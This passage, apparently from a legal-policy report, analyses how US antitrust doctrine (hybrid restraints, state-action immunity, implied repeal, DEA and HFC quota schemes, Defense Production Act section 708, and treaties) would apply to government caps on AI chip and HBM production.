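New York once required liquor shops to charge at least 12 percent more than a wholesaler's posted price for a bottle. Shops usually bought by the case, and wholesalers could cut the case price without cutting the posted bottle price. Suppose a wholesaler posted a price of $10 a bottle but sold a case of 12 for $102. A shop would pay $8.50 a bottle and have to charge at least $11.20, a minimum markup of about 32 percent. Wholesalers advertised guaranteed markups of this size to attract shops.

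In June 1981 a shop owned by 324 Liquor Corporation sold two bottles to state investigators for less than the legal minimum price, though still for 18 percent more than it had paid. The state suspended the shop's licence for ten days, and the shop challenged the pricing law.

In *324 Liquor Corp. v. Duffy* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state law setting minimum retail liquor prices violated the Sherman Act. The state punished shops that charged less than the minimum, but private wholesalers decided how high it was. The Court called this a "hybrid" restraint because it combined government enforcement with private decisions, and held that Section 1 could apply to it. The U.S. Department of Justice had supported the retailer, 324 Liquor, in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Appellant*.

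New York officials could grant exceptions, and legislators often discussed changing the system, but neither had much control over prices. Justice Lewis Powell suggested that a simpler law requiring shops to charge 112 percent of what they actually paid might have survived. The state would then have set the markup itself.

The New York ruling relied on a per se rule against minimum resale price agreements. The Supreme Court abandoned that rule in 2007, and courts now judge those agreements under the rule of reason. An agreement among rivals to divide output is still illegal per se, so the change would not help chipmakers much.

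A cap on HBM would be a hybrid restraint if the regulator set the total but told SK hynix, Samsung and Micron to divide it among themselves. The companies, not the government, would still have decided the shares, even if exceeding them carried legal penalties. The regulator could avoid the problem by collecting figures from each company separately and setting the shares itself.

Tradable quotas would need similar care. If SK hynix could buy Micron's quota and leave it unused, the two companies could reduce output below the government's limit. A regulator could review each sale and cancel any quota the buyer did not intend to use, or reassign it to another producer.

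A cap might also require chipmakers to announce their planned output. Courts disagree about whether similar state laws, which make alcohol sellers post their prices and keep them for a fixed period, violate the Sherman Act. In *Costco v. Maleng* (2008), the Ninth Circuit found that Washington State's law did, because it helped sellers match each other's prices. The Second Circuit upheld Connecticut's in *Connecticut Fine Wine & Spirits v. Seagull* (2019), reasoning that sellers could comply without agreeing on anything. Chipmakers would avoid this dispute if they reported their plans confidentially to the regulator.

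### State-action immunity

The main protection for restraints imposed by a US state comes from *Parker v. Brown* (1943), a U.S. Supreme Court case about raisins. In 1940 one growing area in California produced almost all the raisins eaten in the United States and nearly half of the world crop. To raise prices, the state limited how much of the crop growers could sell freely. The opinion describes how the scheme divided the raisins.

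| Share of the crop | Permitted use |
|---|---|
| 30 percent | Growers could sell these raisins through ordinary commercial channels |
| 50 percent | A committee sold these raisins in a way meant to keep the market stable, and normally could not sell below the market price |
| At least 20 percent | The committee generally had to use these raisins for by-products or otherwise keep them off the ordinary market |

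The price growers received rose from $45 a ton to $55 or more immediately after the programme took effect, an increase of at least 22 percent. Since 90 to 95 percent of California's raisins went to other states or abroad, most of the buyers who paid more could not vote in California.

Growers helped create the scheme. Ten of them could petition for a programme, and growers nominated candidates for the committee that wrote it. The programme could begin only with the consent of 65 percent of the growers, who also had to own 51 percent of the relevant acreage. But a state commission held a public hearing, could change the committee's plan and had to approve it. Growers who broke the rules could face criminal charges.

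A grower and packer named Brown sued to stop the scheme, and the federal government supported his argument that it violated the Sherman Act. The Supreme Court ruled for California. Chief Justice Harlan Stone assumed that growers could not lawfully have created the same scheme by private agreement. But the state had imposed it "as an act of government", and he found no sign that Congress had meant the Sherman Act to restrain states. The growers' vote was only one of the conditions the state had set for using its own power.

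Stone also wrote that a state cannot give companies immunity merely by authorising them to violate the Sherman Act or declaring their conduct lawful. He left open what would happen if a state joined a private agreement.

#### The two tests

In *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), the Supreme Court set a test for distinguishing a state's own policy from mere permission to collude. California had required wine merchants to follow price schedules that producers or wholesalers chose, without checking whether the prices were reasonable. The Court held that private companies can claim a state's immunity only if the state has clearly expressed a policy of restricting competition and actively supervises how they carry it out.

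The clear-policy test requires more than a general grant of power. In *FTC v. Phoebe Putney Health System* (2013), a public hospital authority in Georgia arranged to buy the only competing hospital in its county. Georgia law allowed hospital authorities to acquire hospitals, but the Supreme Court held that this did not show the state wanted them to eliminate competition. PYMNTS's *US Feds Weigh Impact of SCOTUS Hospital Ruling* notes that the justices unanimously called state-action immunity "disfavored". A state law that merely let an agency license chip factories would probably fail the test too, because an agency can license factories without limiting their output.

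Active supervision was the issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015). North Carolina required six of the board's eight members to be practising dentists, and other dentists elected them. After non-dentists began offering cheaper teeth whitening, dentists complained, mostly about the low prices. Starting in 2006, the board sent at least 47 letters telling the non-dentists and their suppliers to stop, and the non-dentists left the market.

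The board argued that it was a state agency and so did not need supervision. Justice Anthony Kennedy disagreed. If people who work in a market hold a controlling number of seats on the board that regulates it, the state must actively supervise the board. He did not accuse the dentists of bad faith, but thought they could easily confuse their own interests with the public's. The supervisor must meet four requirements:

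- It must examine the substance of the decision, not just the procedure.
- It must have the power to veto or change the decision.
- It must actually review the decision, since the possibility of review is not enough.
- It must not be active in the market itself.

In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992), insurers had jointly set fees that took effect unless state officials objected. The Supreme Court held that the officials' unused power to object did not count as active supervision.

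### A cap imposed by one state

TSMC and Intel both make advanced chips in Arizona. If the state legislature set a quota for each factory by law, the companies could rely on both the Berkeley and raisin cases, because the state would have ordered the quotas and the companies would not have made any agreement.

The legislature might instead tell a state agency to limit AI chip production and set each factory's quota. That law would state the policy clearly, and the agency probably would not need separate supervision if full-time officials with no stake in the industry made the decisions. The Supreme Court said in a 1985 case that state agencies likely do not need such supervision, and Kennedy limited that statement only for boards dominated by market participants.

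A quota board staffed by chipmakers would be much riskier. Suppose Arizona creates a five-member board, and three members are executives at companies with chip factories in the state. The board sets next year's quotas and sends them to the governor's office, which has 30 days to object but does not respond. The law would pass the clear-policy test, but the quotas would fail the supervision test. Customers could then sue the companies, and a court might treat the quotas as an ordinary agreement to limit output.

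Arizona could reduce the risk by having an independent official review the quotas. The official would need production data and enough expertise to ask why one company's share had grown and another's had not. A written decision would help the companies prove later that the review took place.

Replacing one of the three executives might not be enough. In his dissent in the dental case, Justice Samuel Alito complained that the Court had not defined "controlling number" or said whether it meant a majority of the board. Two executives could still control a board if the other members routinely accepted their proposals. Making chipmakers nonvoting advisers would be safer.

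Even a lawful Arizona cap would do little to slow AI, because producers could increase output elsewhere. The state might also face constitutional objections if the cap interfered too much with interstate or foreign trade.

### Why state-action immunity does not cover other governments

The immunity rests on the relationship between Congress and the states. Stone would not assume that Congress had taken away a state's control over its own officials without saying so. He also assumed that Congress could have banned the raisin scheme.

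That reasoning does not apply to a federal agency. The Sherman Act and the agency's powers both come from Congress, so a court has to decide how two federal statutes fit together. It also does not apply to South Korea or Taiwan, which are not part of the American federal system. A company that follows a South Korean or Taiwanese order would have to rely on other defences, such as foreign sovereign compulsion.

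An antitrust suit against the federal government itself is unlikely to succeed. In *United States Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004), a maker of mail sacks accused the Postal Service of suppressing competition. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the Postal Service because it was part of the federal government.

The government's immunity does not automatically cover companies that work with it. In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), a power company defended restrictions on competition partly by citing its contracts with a federal agency. The Supreme Court said that government contracting officers cannot grant immunity from the Sherman Act. If an official signed a contract with three HBM makers to limit their output, the contract would protect the makers only if a federal statute gave it that effect.

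Federal prosecutors would be unlikely to challenge a cap that the president supported. The FTC used to be more independent of the president than the Justice Department, but Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* reports that a recent Supreme Court decision left it just as answerable to the White House. A later administration could take a different view and bring criminal antitrust charges, since the government generally has five years to do so, longer than a presidential term. Private buyers and state attorneys general could sue in the meantime.

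### Implied repeal

Congress sometimes states in a regulatory law whether antitrust law still applies. For example, the Webb-Pomerene Act exempts some export associations, while the Telecommunications Act of 1996 preserves antitrust law. If Congress says nothing, a court may still find that the regulatory law displaces antitrust law. This is called implied repeal, although the Sherman Act stays in force and the court only declines to apply it to the conduct in question.

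The Supreme Court was at first very reluctant to find that a regulatory law had implicitly repealed antitrust law. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), it called implied repeals "strongly disfavored" and blocked a merger under antitrust law even though a federal banking regulator had approved it. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange*, decided the same year, the Court said it would find an implied repeal only if the regulatory law could not work otherwise, and then only "to the minimum extent necessary".

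In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to an agreement among exchange members to fix commissions on sales under $500,000. Congress had given the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) direct power over those commissions, and the SEC had actively reviewed them for 15 years. The Court reasoned that brokers could not follow two conflicting sets of rules.

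By then Congress and the SEC had decided to end some of the fixed commissions. The Court still blocked the antitrust claim for the future as well as the past, because the SEC could allow fixed rates again under certain conditions. Companies might therefore still be protected from antitrust suits over a form of cooperation that a chip regulator had stopped approving, if Congress had given the regulator the power to approve it again.

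#### Credit Suisse v. Billing

The modern test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Credit Suisse Securities (USA) LLC v. Billing* (2007). Sixty investors had sued ten investment banks that helped several hundred technology companies go public. Banks may lawfully work together on such offerings, but the investors alleged that these banks had agreed to sell popular shares only to customers who promised to buy more later at rising prices, pay excessive commissions or buy less attractive shares as well.

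Justice Stephen Breyer considered four factors:

- whether the regulator had legal authority over the conduct
- whether it used that authority
- whether applying both sets of laws could lead to conflicting requirements
- whether the conduct was central to the field that Congress had told the regulator to oversee

The banks easily satisfied three of these. The dispute was over conflict. The SEC had already disapproved of the practices, so the investors saw no conflict between two laws that both prohibited them. Breyer nevertheless found the laws "clearly incompatible". Banks could lawfully ask customers how many shares they hoped to own in the long term, but could not seek orders for the days just after the sale. A single conversation might be evidence of either, and juries in different courts could draw the line in different places. Banks might then avoid useful, lawful cooperation for fear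 of being sued.

Breyer also thought the investors had little need for antitrust law. The SEC enforced its own rules and had to consider competition when writing them, and investors could seek damages under securities law.

### Whether a chip regulator's order would qualify

The Commerce Department's export-control agency already regulates advanced AI chips under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can require licences to export them, and it applies some controls to foreign-made chips produced with American technology. The act does not expressly let the agency limit how many chips an American factory makes.

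The agency has tried to limit quantities before. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have capped how much AI computing power companies could export to many countries, but it dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. Even that rule would have limited only exports to particular places, not total production.

The agency might try to make an output limit a condition of each export licence. If companies relied on that condition in an antitrust case, the court would have to decide whether the 2018 act allowed it. It would probably interpret the act for itself, because in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court ended the general practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

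Congress could instead create a chip regulator with explicit power to set quotas. The comparison below assumes that neither law mentions antitrust. The last row covers another reason Breyer ruled for the banks.

| Factor | Share sales in *Credit Suisse* | Output limit by the export-control agency | Output limit by a new chip regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Extensive | Doubtful for total output | Clear, if Congress grants it |
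| Use of that authority | Continuous | Established for exports only | None at first |
| Conflict with antitrust law | Serious | Little if the agency sets each quota itself | Serious only if the law requires or encourages companies to cooperate |
| Central to the field | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Other remedy for buyers | Damages under securities law | None | Only if Congress adds one |

An export-control order would therefore be a weak basis for implied repeal. A new regulator would be a stronger one, especially once it had set quotas and inspected factories for a few years.

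A chipmaker that only obeyed its own quota might not need implied repeal, since it would not have agreed to anything. This defence could work even if a court later decided that the agency had exceeded its powers, because a company that believed the order was binding would still have had a reason to cut output without consulting its rivals. Implied repeal would matter most if the regulator asked chipmakers to plan quotas together, share forecasts or coordinate the closure of production lines.

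#### How far the cooperation could go

Chipmakers would have a reasonable argument for immunity if the regulator held such meetings. If it allowed SK hynix, Samsung and Micron to discuss how quickly each could reduce output, but not what they would charge, a jury might struggle to decide whether a remark about demand from Nvidia concerned production or prices. Companies that feared treble damages for an ambiguous remark might refuse to share information the regulator needed. Breyer relied on similar concerns in the case about the banks.

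According to a commentary published by Competition Policy International, Breyer considerably weakened the older test. On this reading, immunity no longer requires antitrust and regulatory law to conflict, and an overlap between them may be enough. That would help chipmakers under almost any detailed cap.

Rebarber, in *Credit Suisse v. Billing*, reads the decision more narrowly, as a consistent extension of earlier rulings with limited effect in other regulated industries. The treatise chapter *The Doctrine of Implied Repeal and the Federal Instrumentality Rule* agrees that the Supreme Court has loosened its approach since the first securities cases, but calls the effect of *Credit Suisse* uncertain.

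The narrower reading seems safer for chipmakers. The banks had to cooperate to sell new shares, and the SEC had supervised that cooperation for decades. HBM makers can obey individual quotas without meeting each other, so a court could let the cap work while leaving most of antitrust law in force. The investors also had claims under securities law, and buyers who overpaid for memory would have no equivalent. A court might protect production meetings that the regulator required and attended, but it would have little reason to protect a private conversation about prices afterwards.

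Courts have recently been reluctant to extend antitrust immunity in agriculture. In a suit over shepherds' pay, ranches in the Western Range Association argued that federal rules for temporary farm workers' visas protected them from a wage-fixing claim. The court rejected this argument, according to A&O Shearman's *Shepherds Survive Wage Fixing Suit Against Western Range Association*. It also refused to treat the association and its members as a single company, because the ranches had separate owners and competed for workers. Chipmakers that formed an alliance to manage a cap would have the same difficulty.

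Even an express exemption might not cover everything companies do under it. *Regulated Industries* (2025), a chapter in a legal review, discusses a suit in which dairy farmers accused cooperatives of conspiring to reduce the prices farmers received for milk. Federal law lets farmers market their products together, but the court held that this did not allow an agreement to pay those farmers less. It refused to widen the exemption by considering how the government regulates the dairy industry as a whole.

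A chip cap's protection against antitrust claims could also weaken over time. Bloomberg Law's *Deregulatory Zeal May Bring Antitrust Risk to Finance* (2025) warns that companies in regulated industries may face new antitrust claims as the government dismantles the rules that supported implied repeal. If a future administration kept the chip quotas but dismissed the inspectors and stopped attending production meetings, the companies could no longer point to active regulation. They might have to stop holding those meetings even though the cap was still in force.

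## Statutes and treaties that have protected output limits

American law already limits how much oxycodone drugmakers may produce and how much refrigerant gas chemical companies may make or import. These companies compete with one another, but obeying the limits does not make them a cartel.

Congress has mostly protected output limits in two ways. In the first, a government agency sets each company's quota, so the companies don't need to agree on output among themselves. In the second, competitors may cooperate under official supervision, and a statute protects them from antitrust claims if they follow the rules. International agreements have used both approaches, but in American courts the companies' protection came from the statutes that implemented those agreements.

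| Scheme | Who sets the total | Who divides it | What competitors may discuss | Antitrust protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug quotas | Drug Enforcement Administration | The same agency, after separate applications | Nothing | No exemption; each company obeys an order |
| Allowances for ozone-depleting gases and HFCs | Congress, on a fixed schedule | Environmental Protection Agency, mostly by past output | Sales of allowances | No exemption; each company obeys an order |
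| Farm marketing agreements and orders | Secretary of Agriculture, usually on an industry committee's advice | The same percentage applies to everyone | Crop size and proposed limits, in committee | Express exemption for agreements with the Secretary |
| Defense Production Act, section 708 | Companies and officials, in an approved plan | The same plan | Subjects within the approved plan | A defence that the companies must prove |
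| International oil-sharing programme | Governments, by an agreed formula | Governments, with oil companies redirecting cargoes | Supplies and shipments, under an approved plan | A defence that the companies must prove |

The last two schemes are mainly for increasing or sharing supplies in an emergency. They are useful models for supervising rivals but weaker precedents for an output cap.

### Drug quotas

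Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a quota scheme for AI chips that borrows from the American system for controlled drugs. Under section 826 of title 21 of the U.S. Code, the Attorney General sets an annual limit on the total manufacture of each drug in the two most tightly controlled categories. Each limit must cover medical, scientific and industrial needs, exports and reserve stocks. The Attorney General has delegated this job to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

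Each registered manufacturer then applies for its own quota. The DEA considers the company's sales and inventory, its production cycle, the supply of raw materials, and emergencies such as strikes and fires. A company that has not made the drug in recent years can also apply, so established producers do not automatically keep the whole market.

If the DEA lowers the total, every quota falls by the same percentage. Suppose a chip regulator used this rule for three companies with quotas of 500,000, 250,000 and 250,000 AI chips. A 10 percent cut would reduce the quotas to 450,000, 225,000 and 225,000. If one of the smaller companies had already made 240,000 chips that year, the regulator would subtract the extra 15,000 from its next quota.

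A manufacturer can request a larger quota at any time during the year. For some drugs on the official shortage list, the DEA has 30 days to grant the increase or explain in writing why it is unnecessary.

The DEA's 2026 totals include 12,000 grams of MDMA, 50,000 grams of psilocybin and 1,523,040 grams of delta-9-THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis (PolicyRisk, *DEA Caps Ephedrine Quotas*, 2026). The agency cut oxycodone by more than 6 percent and raised morphine by 10.5 percent, about a month after proposing a small cut to morphine. It published the figures on 5 January, 35 days after the statutory deadline (Anson, *DEA Cuts Oxycodone Supply, But Raises Production of Morphine in Surprise Move*, 2026). Such delays would be expensive for chipmakers, because they plan production months ahead.

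The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) received 5,044 comments on its proposed production quotas, many from patients who had trouble filling prescriptions. One manufacturer asked to see the data behind the quotas. The agency explained in *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026) that it refused because the data included confidential business information. A chip regulator would have the same reason to withhold its data.

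Section 826 contains no antitrust exemption. A company that makes only what the DEA allows is obeying an order, as Berkeley's landlords were, but agreements between companies on prices or customers remain subject to competition law. In 2019 more than 40 states alleged that the drugmakers Teva and Actavis had divided customers for an extended-release amphetamine medicine. Federal quotas already limited the supply of amphetamine.

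### Allowances for refrigerants

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer. In 1990 Congress added a schedule to the Clean Air Act for phasing out CFCs and other ozone-depleting substances. The Environmental Protection Agency gives each company allowances for these substances, usually in proportion to what it made or imported in a past period, and a company may not exceed them. As the schedule advances, each company can use a smaller share of its original allowances.

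HCFC-22, a refrigerant used in older air conditioners, was one of the last of these gases to be phased out. In 2015 the EPA let companies produce or import about 10,000 tonnes for use in the United States. The limit fell to about 1,800 tonnes by 2019 and to zero in 2020.

Many companies replaced these gases with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but do warm the climate. The American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of 2020 cuts HFC production and consumption in steps, to 60 percent of a historical baseline from 2024 to 2028 and 15 percent from 2036. For 2026, it limits production to about 229.5 million tonnes and consumption (production plus imports minus exports) to about 181.5 million. Both limits are in carbon dioxide equivalent, so a company can make more of a gas that causes less warming.

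An AI chip cap could use a similar unit, such as total computing power. If regulators counted only chips, producers would have a reason to make each one as powerful as possible. Under a limit on total computing power, a company could make either 1,000 chips of a given speed or 500 that were twice as fast.

Allocating allowances based on past output gives companies a reason to argue over the base period. For HFCs, the EPA averaged each company's three highest years between 2011 and 2019, and initially set some allowances aside for newcomers. Companies that wanted a different method sued, and a federal appeals court rejected their challenge in *IGas Holdings v. EPA* (2025). The choice of base year could be worth billions of dollars in HBM, where Samsung has been catching up with SK hynix.

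HFC companies may also sell allowances to each other. The seller normally gives up an extra 5 percent of the amount sold, so the total falls slightly with each trade. The HFC statute does not exempt these sales from antitrust law. The 1990 law that created a market in sulphur dioxide allowances for power plants expressly kept antitrust law in force for trades.

Free allowances can be very profitable when a limit raises prices. Partly for this reason, Congress taxed ozone-depleting chemicals from 1990, starting at $1.37 a pound for the main CFCs. In the earlier chip example, a cap of 700,000 chips raised the price from $10,000 to $15,600. A $5,600 tax per chip would take the whole increase and leave chipmakers with $2.8 billion in profit, less than the $4 billion they earned before the cap. Buyers would still pay more, but chipmakers would have no obvious financial reason to ask for the cap.

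### Agricultural marketing agreements

Farm law goes further than the drug and refrigerant statutes because it exempts an agreement among competitors outright. The Agricultural Marketing Agreement Act of 1937 lets the Secretary of Agriculture sign marketing agreements with growers and handlers, the latter being companies that pack, process or ship a crop. The Secretary must first give notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Under section 608b of title 7, making such an agreement does not violate federal antitrust law.

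A marketing agreement binds only those who sign it. The Secretary can bind every handler in a region by issuing a marketing order. Handlers of at least half the crop must normally sign a matching agreement, and two-thirds of the growers, by number or volume, must approve the order. If the handlers refuse to sign, the Secretary can still issue the order with the growers' support after finding it necessary.

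For decades a federal order worked much like the California raisin programme that the Supreme Court upheld in 1943. A committee of growers and packers estimated the crop and recommended how much to keep off the open market, and the Department of Agriculture decided whether to approve the figure. This reserve was 47 percent of the crop in 2002–2003 and 30 percent the following year.

The government fined the Hornes, a California family, about $680,000 for refusing to hand over their reserve raisins, a sum that included the raisins' value. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not take the raisins without paying for them. Chief Justice John Roberts acknowledged that a limit on production might cost a grower just as much, but the Constitution treats a physical taking differently. A cap on AI chip production would therefore raise fewer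 constitutional problems than a requirement that producers surrender surplus chips to a government stockpile.

The exemption for marketing agreements covers only conduct the Secretary has approved. In 1938 prosecutors charged milk distributors, a farmers' cooperative, a union and others with fixing milk prices and controlling supply in Chicago. A trial judge dismissed most of the case because the 1937 act had given the Secretary power over milk marketing. The Supreme Court reversed in *United States v. Borden* (1939). The Secretary had not approved the conduct in the indictment, and the Court held that his power to make marketing agreements did not by itself exempt that conduct.

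If Congress copied section 608b for chips, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron could sign an output agreement with the Secretary of Commerce and rely on its antitrust exemption. They would lose that protection if they made a second agreement about prices, or began cutting output while the Secretary was still considering their proposal.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, to give the president power over industrial production. Section 708 allows competitors to make "voluntary agreements" that serve national defence. The FTC describes the section as a limited antitrust exemption for solving production and distribution problems. Section 708 is the closest thing in current American law to a general procedure for supervised cooperation among rivals.

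#### How companies get an agreement

Section 708, at section 4558 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, normally requires these steps:

1. The president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or its preparedness programmes.
2. An official to whom the president has delegated the task consults the Attorney General and the FTC, obtains the Attorney General's approval to approach companies, and issues rules for making agreements.
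3. The official announces each drafting meeting at least seven days ahead and chairs it. The Attorney General and the FTC chair, or their delegates, also take part, and both receive a verbatim transcript.
4. The official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress.
5. The Attorney General finds that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the purpose, and publishes that finding.

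The companies can then adopt "plans of action", which explain how they will carry out the agreement and need the same approval. A federal employee must attend every meeting held to carry out the agreement or a plan, and the companies must keep minutes and records for officials to inspect. The public can attend and read the transcripts, except where the law protects classified material, trade secrets or other confidential information.

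An agreement expires after five years unless the official and the Attorney General approve it again. Either of them can also change or end it at any time, after consulting the other and the FTC. Once an agreement ends, the companies are still protected for what they did under it, but not for anything they do later.

#### What the defence covers

Section 708 originally let the president grant companies immunity for almost anything they did at his request under a voluntary agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020). In 1975 Congress replaced that power with a much narrower defence, which companies must raise in court.

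Under the current defence, a company has to prove that it followed the statute and the regulations, and that its conduct fell within the approved agreement or plan. The defence fails if the plaintiff shows that the company acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law. Full immunity would usually let a company have a lawsuit dismissed early, but with only this defence a chipmaker might spend years producing documents even if it wins.

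An amendment in the U.S. Code added that the government must have "authorized and actively supervised" the agreement. This wording resembles the Supreme Court's test for companies that claim a US state's antitrust immunity, but courts would not have to interpret the two tests the same way.

The defence applies to federal antitrust law and similar state laws. The Congressional Research Service thinks it probably does not cover state consumer-protection claims, which plaintiffs in a generic-drug case brought alongside antitrust claims to challenge alleged price fixing. Congress could amend the law to extend the defence to those claims.

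#### Orders under the act

A provision next to section 708 of the Defense Production Act protects people from damages and penalties for obeying an order under the act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. But section 708 states that no other part of the act gives anyone immunity or a defence under antitrust law, so the provision would not give a chipmaker with a government quota a defence to an antitrust claim.

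A chipmaker given its quota by an order could still rely on the reasoning of the Berkeley case, but the order would not excuse talking with a rival about how to comply.

#### Status in 2026

Congress has to renew most of the Defense Production Act periodically and has sometimes missed the deadline. Taxpayers for Common Sense lists lapses from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. In December 2025 Congress moved the expiry date to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, also from the Congressional Research Service, describes a House bill that would extend the act for another five years.

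The government was still awarding money under the act three weeks after the September deadline, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). These awards alone do not prove that Congress renewed the act, since agencies can sometimes keep spending money they already have.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act stays in force whether or not Congress renews the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists it among four provisions with no expiry date, including the one that protects people who obey orders under the Act. The five-year limit applies only to individual voluntary agreements.

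#### Recent agreements

The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 during the COVID-19 pandemic. It published a draft agreement on medical supplies in May 2020 and the final version on 17 August. The draft allowed companies to share information about supply problems and future demand, and to cooperate in making and distributing equipment. The antitrust defence covered only acts that an agency official oversaw and approved. The agreement was due to run until 17 August 2025, according to the Federal Register (2021).

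The next agreement covered nuclear fuel. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to seek agreements with American nuclear companies, partly because the country relied heavily on foreign uranium. The department issued its rules in August in *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (2025) and proposed an agreement in November. The Federal Register (2025) published the Justice Department's finding on 19 December, about seven months after the order.

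The department revised the agreement in 2026, and in April the Justice Department approved a version with three committees. One covers the supply of nuclear material, another covers the use of fuel, and the third covers several subjects, including workforce, supply chains and finance. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2026) says the purpose is to ensure enough domestic capacity to keep reactors running.

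The draft nuclear agreement limited direct data sharing among companies and put it under supervision, according to Haynes Boone's *The DOE's Proposed Nuclear Fuel Cycle Consortium* (2025). Yet the Department of Energy (2025) told participants that the committees' work would "need to be driven by industry". Companies can propose ideas without losing their defence. But if they made all the decisions and officials only hosted the meetings, a plaintiff could argue that the government had not actively supervised them.

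Munitions makers may be the next to receive antitrust protection. On 11 June 2026, Trump found that limited capacity and fragile supply chains in the munitions industry might threaten national defence. His order in the Federal Register (2026) authorised the Secretary of War to arrange agreements. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official for industrial policy, said the agreements would let suppliers "communicate and work together, essentially collude", and gave the example of bringing every maker of solid rocket motors into one room, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential ‘collusion’ through Defense Production Act* (2026).

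The Justice Department used more careful wording when it approved the revised nuclear agreement, referring to a "limited antitrust defense" in *Antitrust Division Approves Department of Energy Defense Production Act Consortium’s Updated Voluntary*. A chipmaker's lawyer should give that description more weight than Cadenazzi's.

#### Whether it could cover a chip cap

The pandemic, nuclear and munitions efforts all aimed to increase supply or distribute it better. An agreement to make fewer AI chips would be a very different use of section 708, whose title includes the phrase "expansion of production capacity and supply".

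Chipmakers could argue that the Defense Production Act protects an agreement to limit output, because its operative part allows agreements that "help provide for the national defense" and does not require them to raise output. If the president found that uncontrolled AI development threatened the country, an agreement to slow chip production might qualify, and judges are often reluctant to question a president's view of national security. A plaintiff could answer that Congress wrote the act to strengthen American industry, and that a court should not read an unusual power to restrict output into general language.

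Before approving the agreement, the Attorney General would also have to find that nothing less anticompetitive would reasonably work. If a regulator could give each company a separate quota, it would be hard to explain why the companies needed to meet and divide the market. Using Section 708 would be easier to defend for a narrower task, such as planning how to shut down production lines safely after the government had set the quotas.

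### When a treaty protects a company in an American court

The draft AI treaties that include chip limits would place duties on governments. An American judge would not necessarily treat such a duty as a law that a chipmaker could use in its defence.

The leading case involved José Medellín, a Mexican citizen on death row for a murder in Texas. The police had not told him that he could ask his consulate for help, although a treaty required them to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to reconsider the cases of Medellín and 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but Texas refused.

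In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court sided with Texas. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that the United States had an international duty to obey the International Court of Justice's ruling. But he distinguished "self-executing" treaties, which take effect as domestic law without further legislation, from treaties that are only promises between countries. Under the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. Roberts read this as a commitment to act through the political branches, not an instruction to judges. The Court also held that the president could not make the ruling binding on the states by himself.

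Justice Breyer dissented, arguing that the majority was looking for words that treaties rarely contain. Some countries apply treaties directly in their courts and others always pass a statute first, so negotiators have little reason to write a clause about domestic effect. Breyer would have considered the treaty's subject and whether judges could easily apply it. His approach might help a chipmaker if a treaty set exact national quotas, but the majority's approach is the law.

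Suppose a treaty says that each country "shall limit" AI chip production on its territory, and the American producers agree among themselves to share the national limit before Congress passes a statute. Because the treaty does not require the producers themselves to do anything, customers could argue that they had made a private output agreement, and that the treaty does not protect it, just as officials' encouragement did not protect the oil companies in the 1930s.

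Negotiators could try to protect companies by stating clearly in the treaty that it is self-executing and gives them an antitrust defence. If two-thirds of the Senate consented on those terms, the treaty would rank equally with federal statutes, and the newer law would normally prevail in a conflict. Courts try to read a treaty and a statute so that both can apply, so they could easily read a treaty that mentioned only governments and quotas as leaving antitrust law in force. Congress would still have to pay for inspectors and would almost certainly have to create any criminal penalties.

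#### Executive agreements

A president can also make an international agreement without the Senate's consent. If Congress authorises the agreement or passes a law to carry it out, companies can rely on that law. An agreement based only on the president's own power is weaker, because presidents generally cannot override an act of Congress.

A dispute over seed potatoes tested the limits of that power. In 1948 American and Canadian officials agreed that Canada would export seed potatoes only to buyers who promised to keep them from being sold as food. The American government later sued an importer, Guy W. Capps, whose potatoes had ended up with a grocery chain. In 1953 a federal appeals court held the agreement void because Congress had not authorised it and had already provided a different way to restrict potato imports. The Supreme Court affirmed the result in 1955 on other grounds, without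 deciding whether the appeals court was right about executive agreements.

Presidents have had more success with agreements that settle claims against foreign countries. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court let President Carter's agreement to free American hostages in Iran end lawsuits against the Iranian government in American courts. Congress had long accepted such settlements, and in *Medellín* Roberts treated them as a narrow category. Congress has no such tradition of letting presidents suspend antitrust law, and it had to pass a statute to protect the steelmakers whose export limits the State Department had negotiated.

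### Treaties with statutes behind them

#### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, limits production without requiring an agreement among companies. Each country promised to keep its production and consumption of ozone-depleting substances below set levels. The original target for the main CFCs was half of the 1986 level by the late 1990s, but later changes required wealthy countries to stop almost all production by 1996. In the United States, the Clean Air Act and the EPA's allowances turned the national limits into legal obligations for each company.

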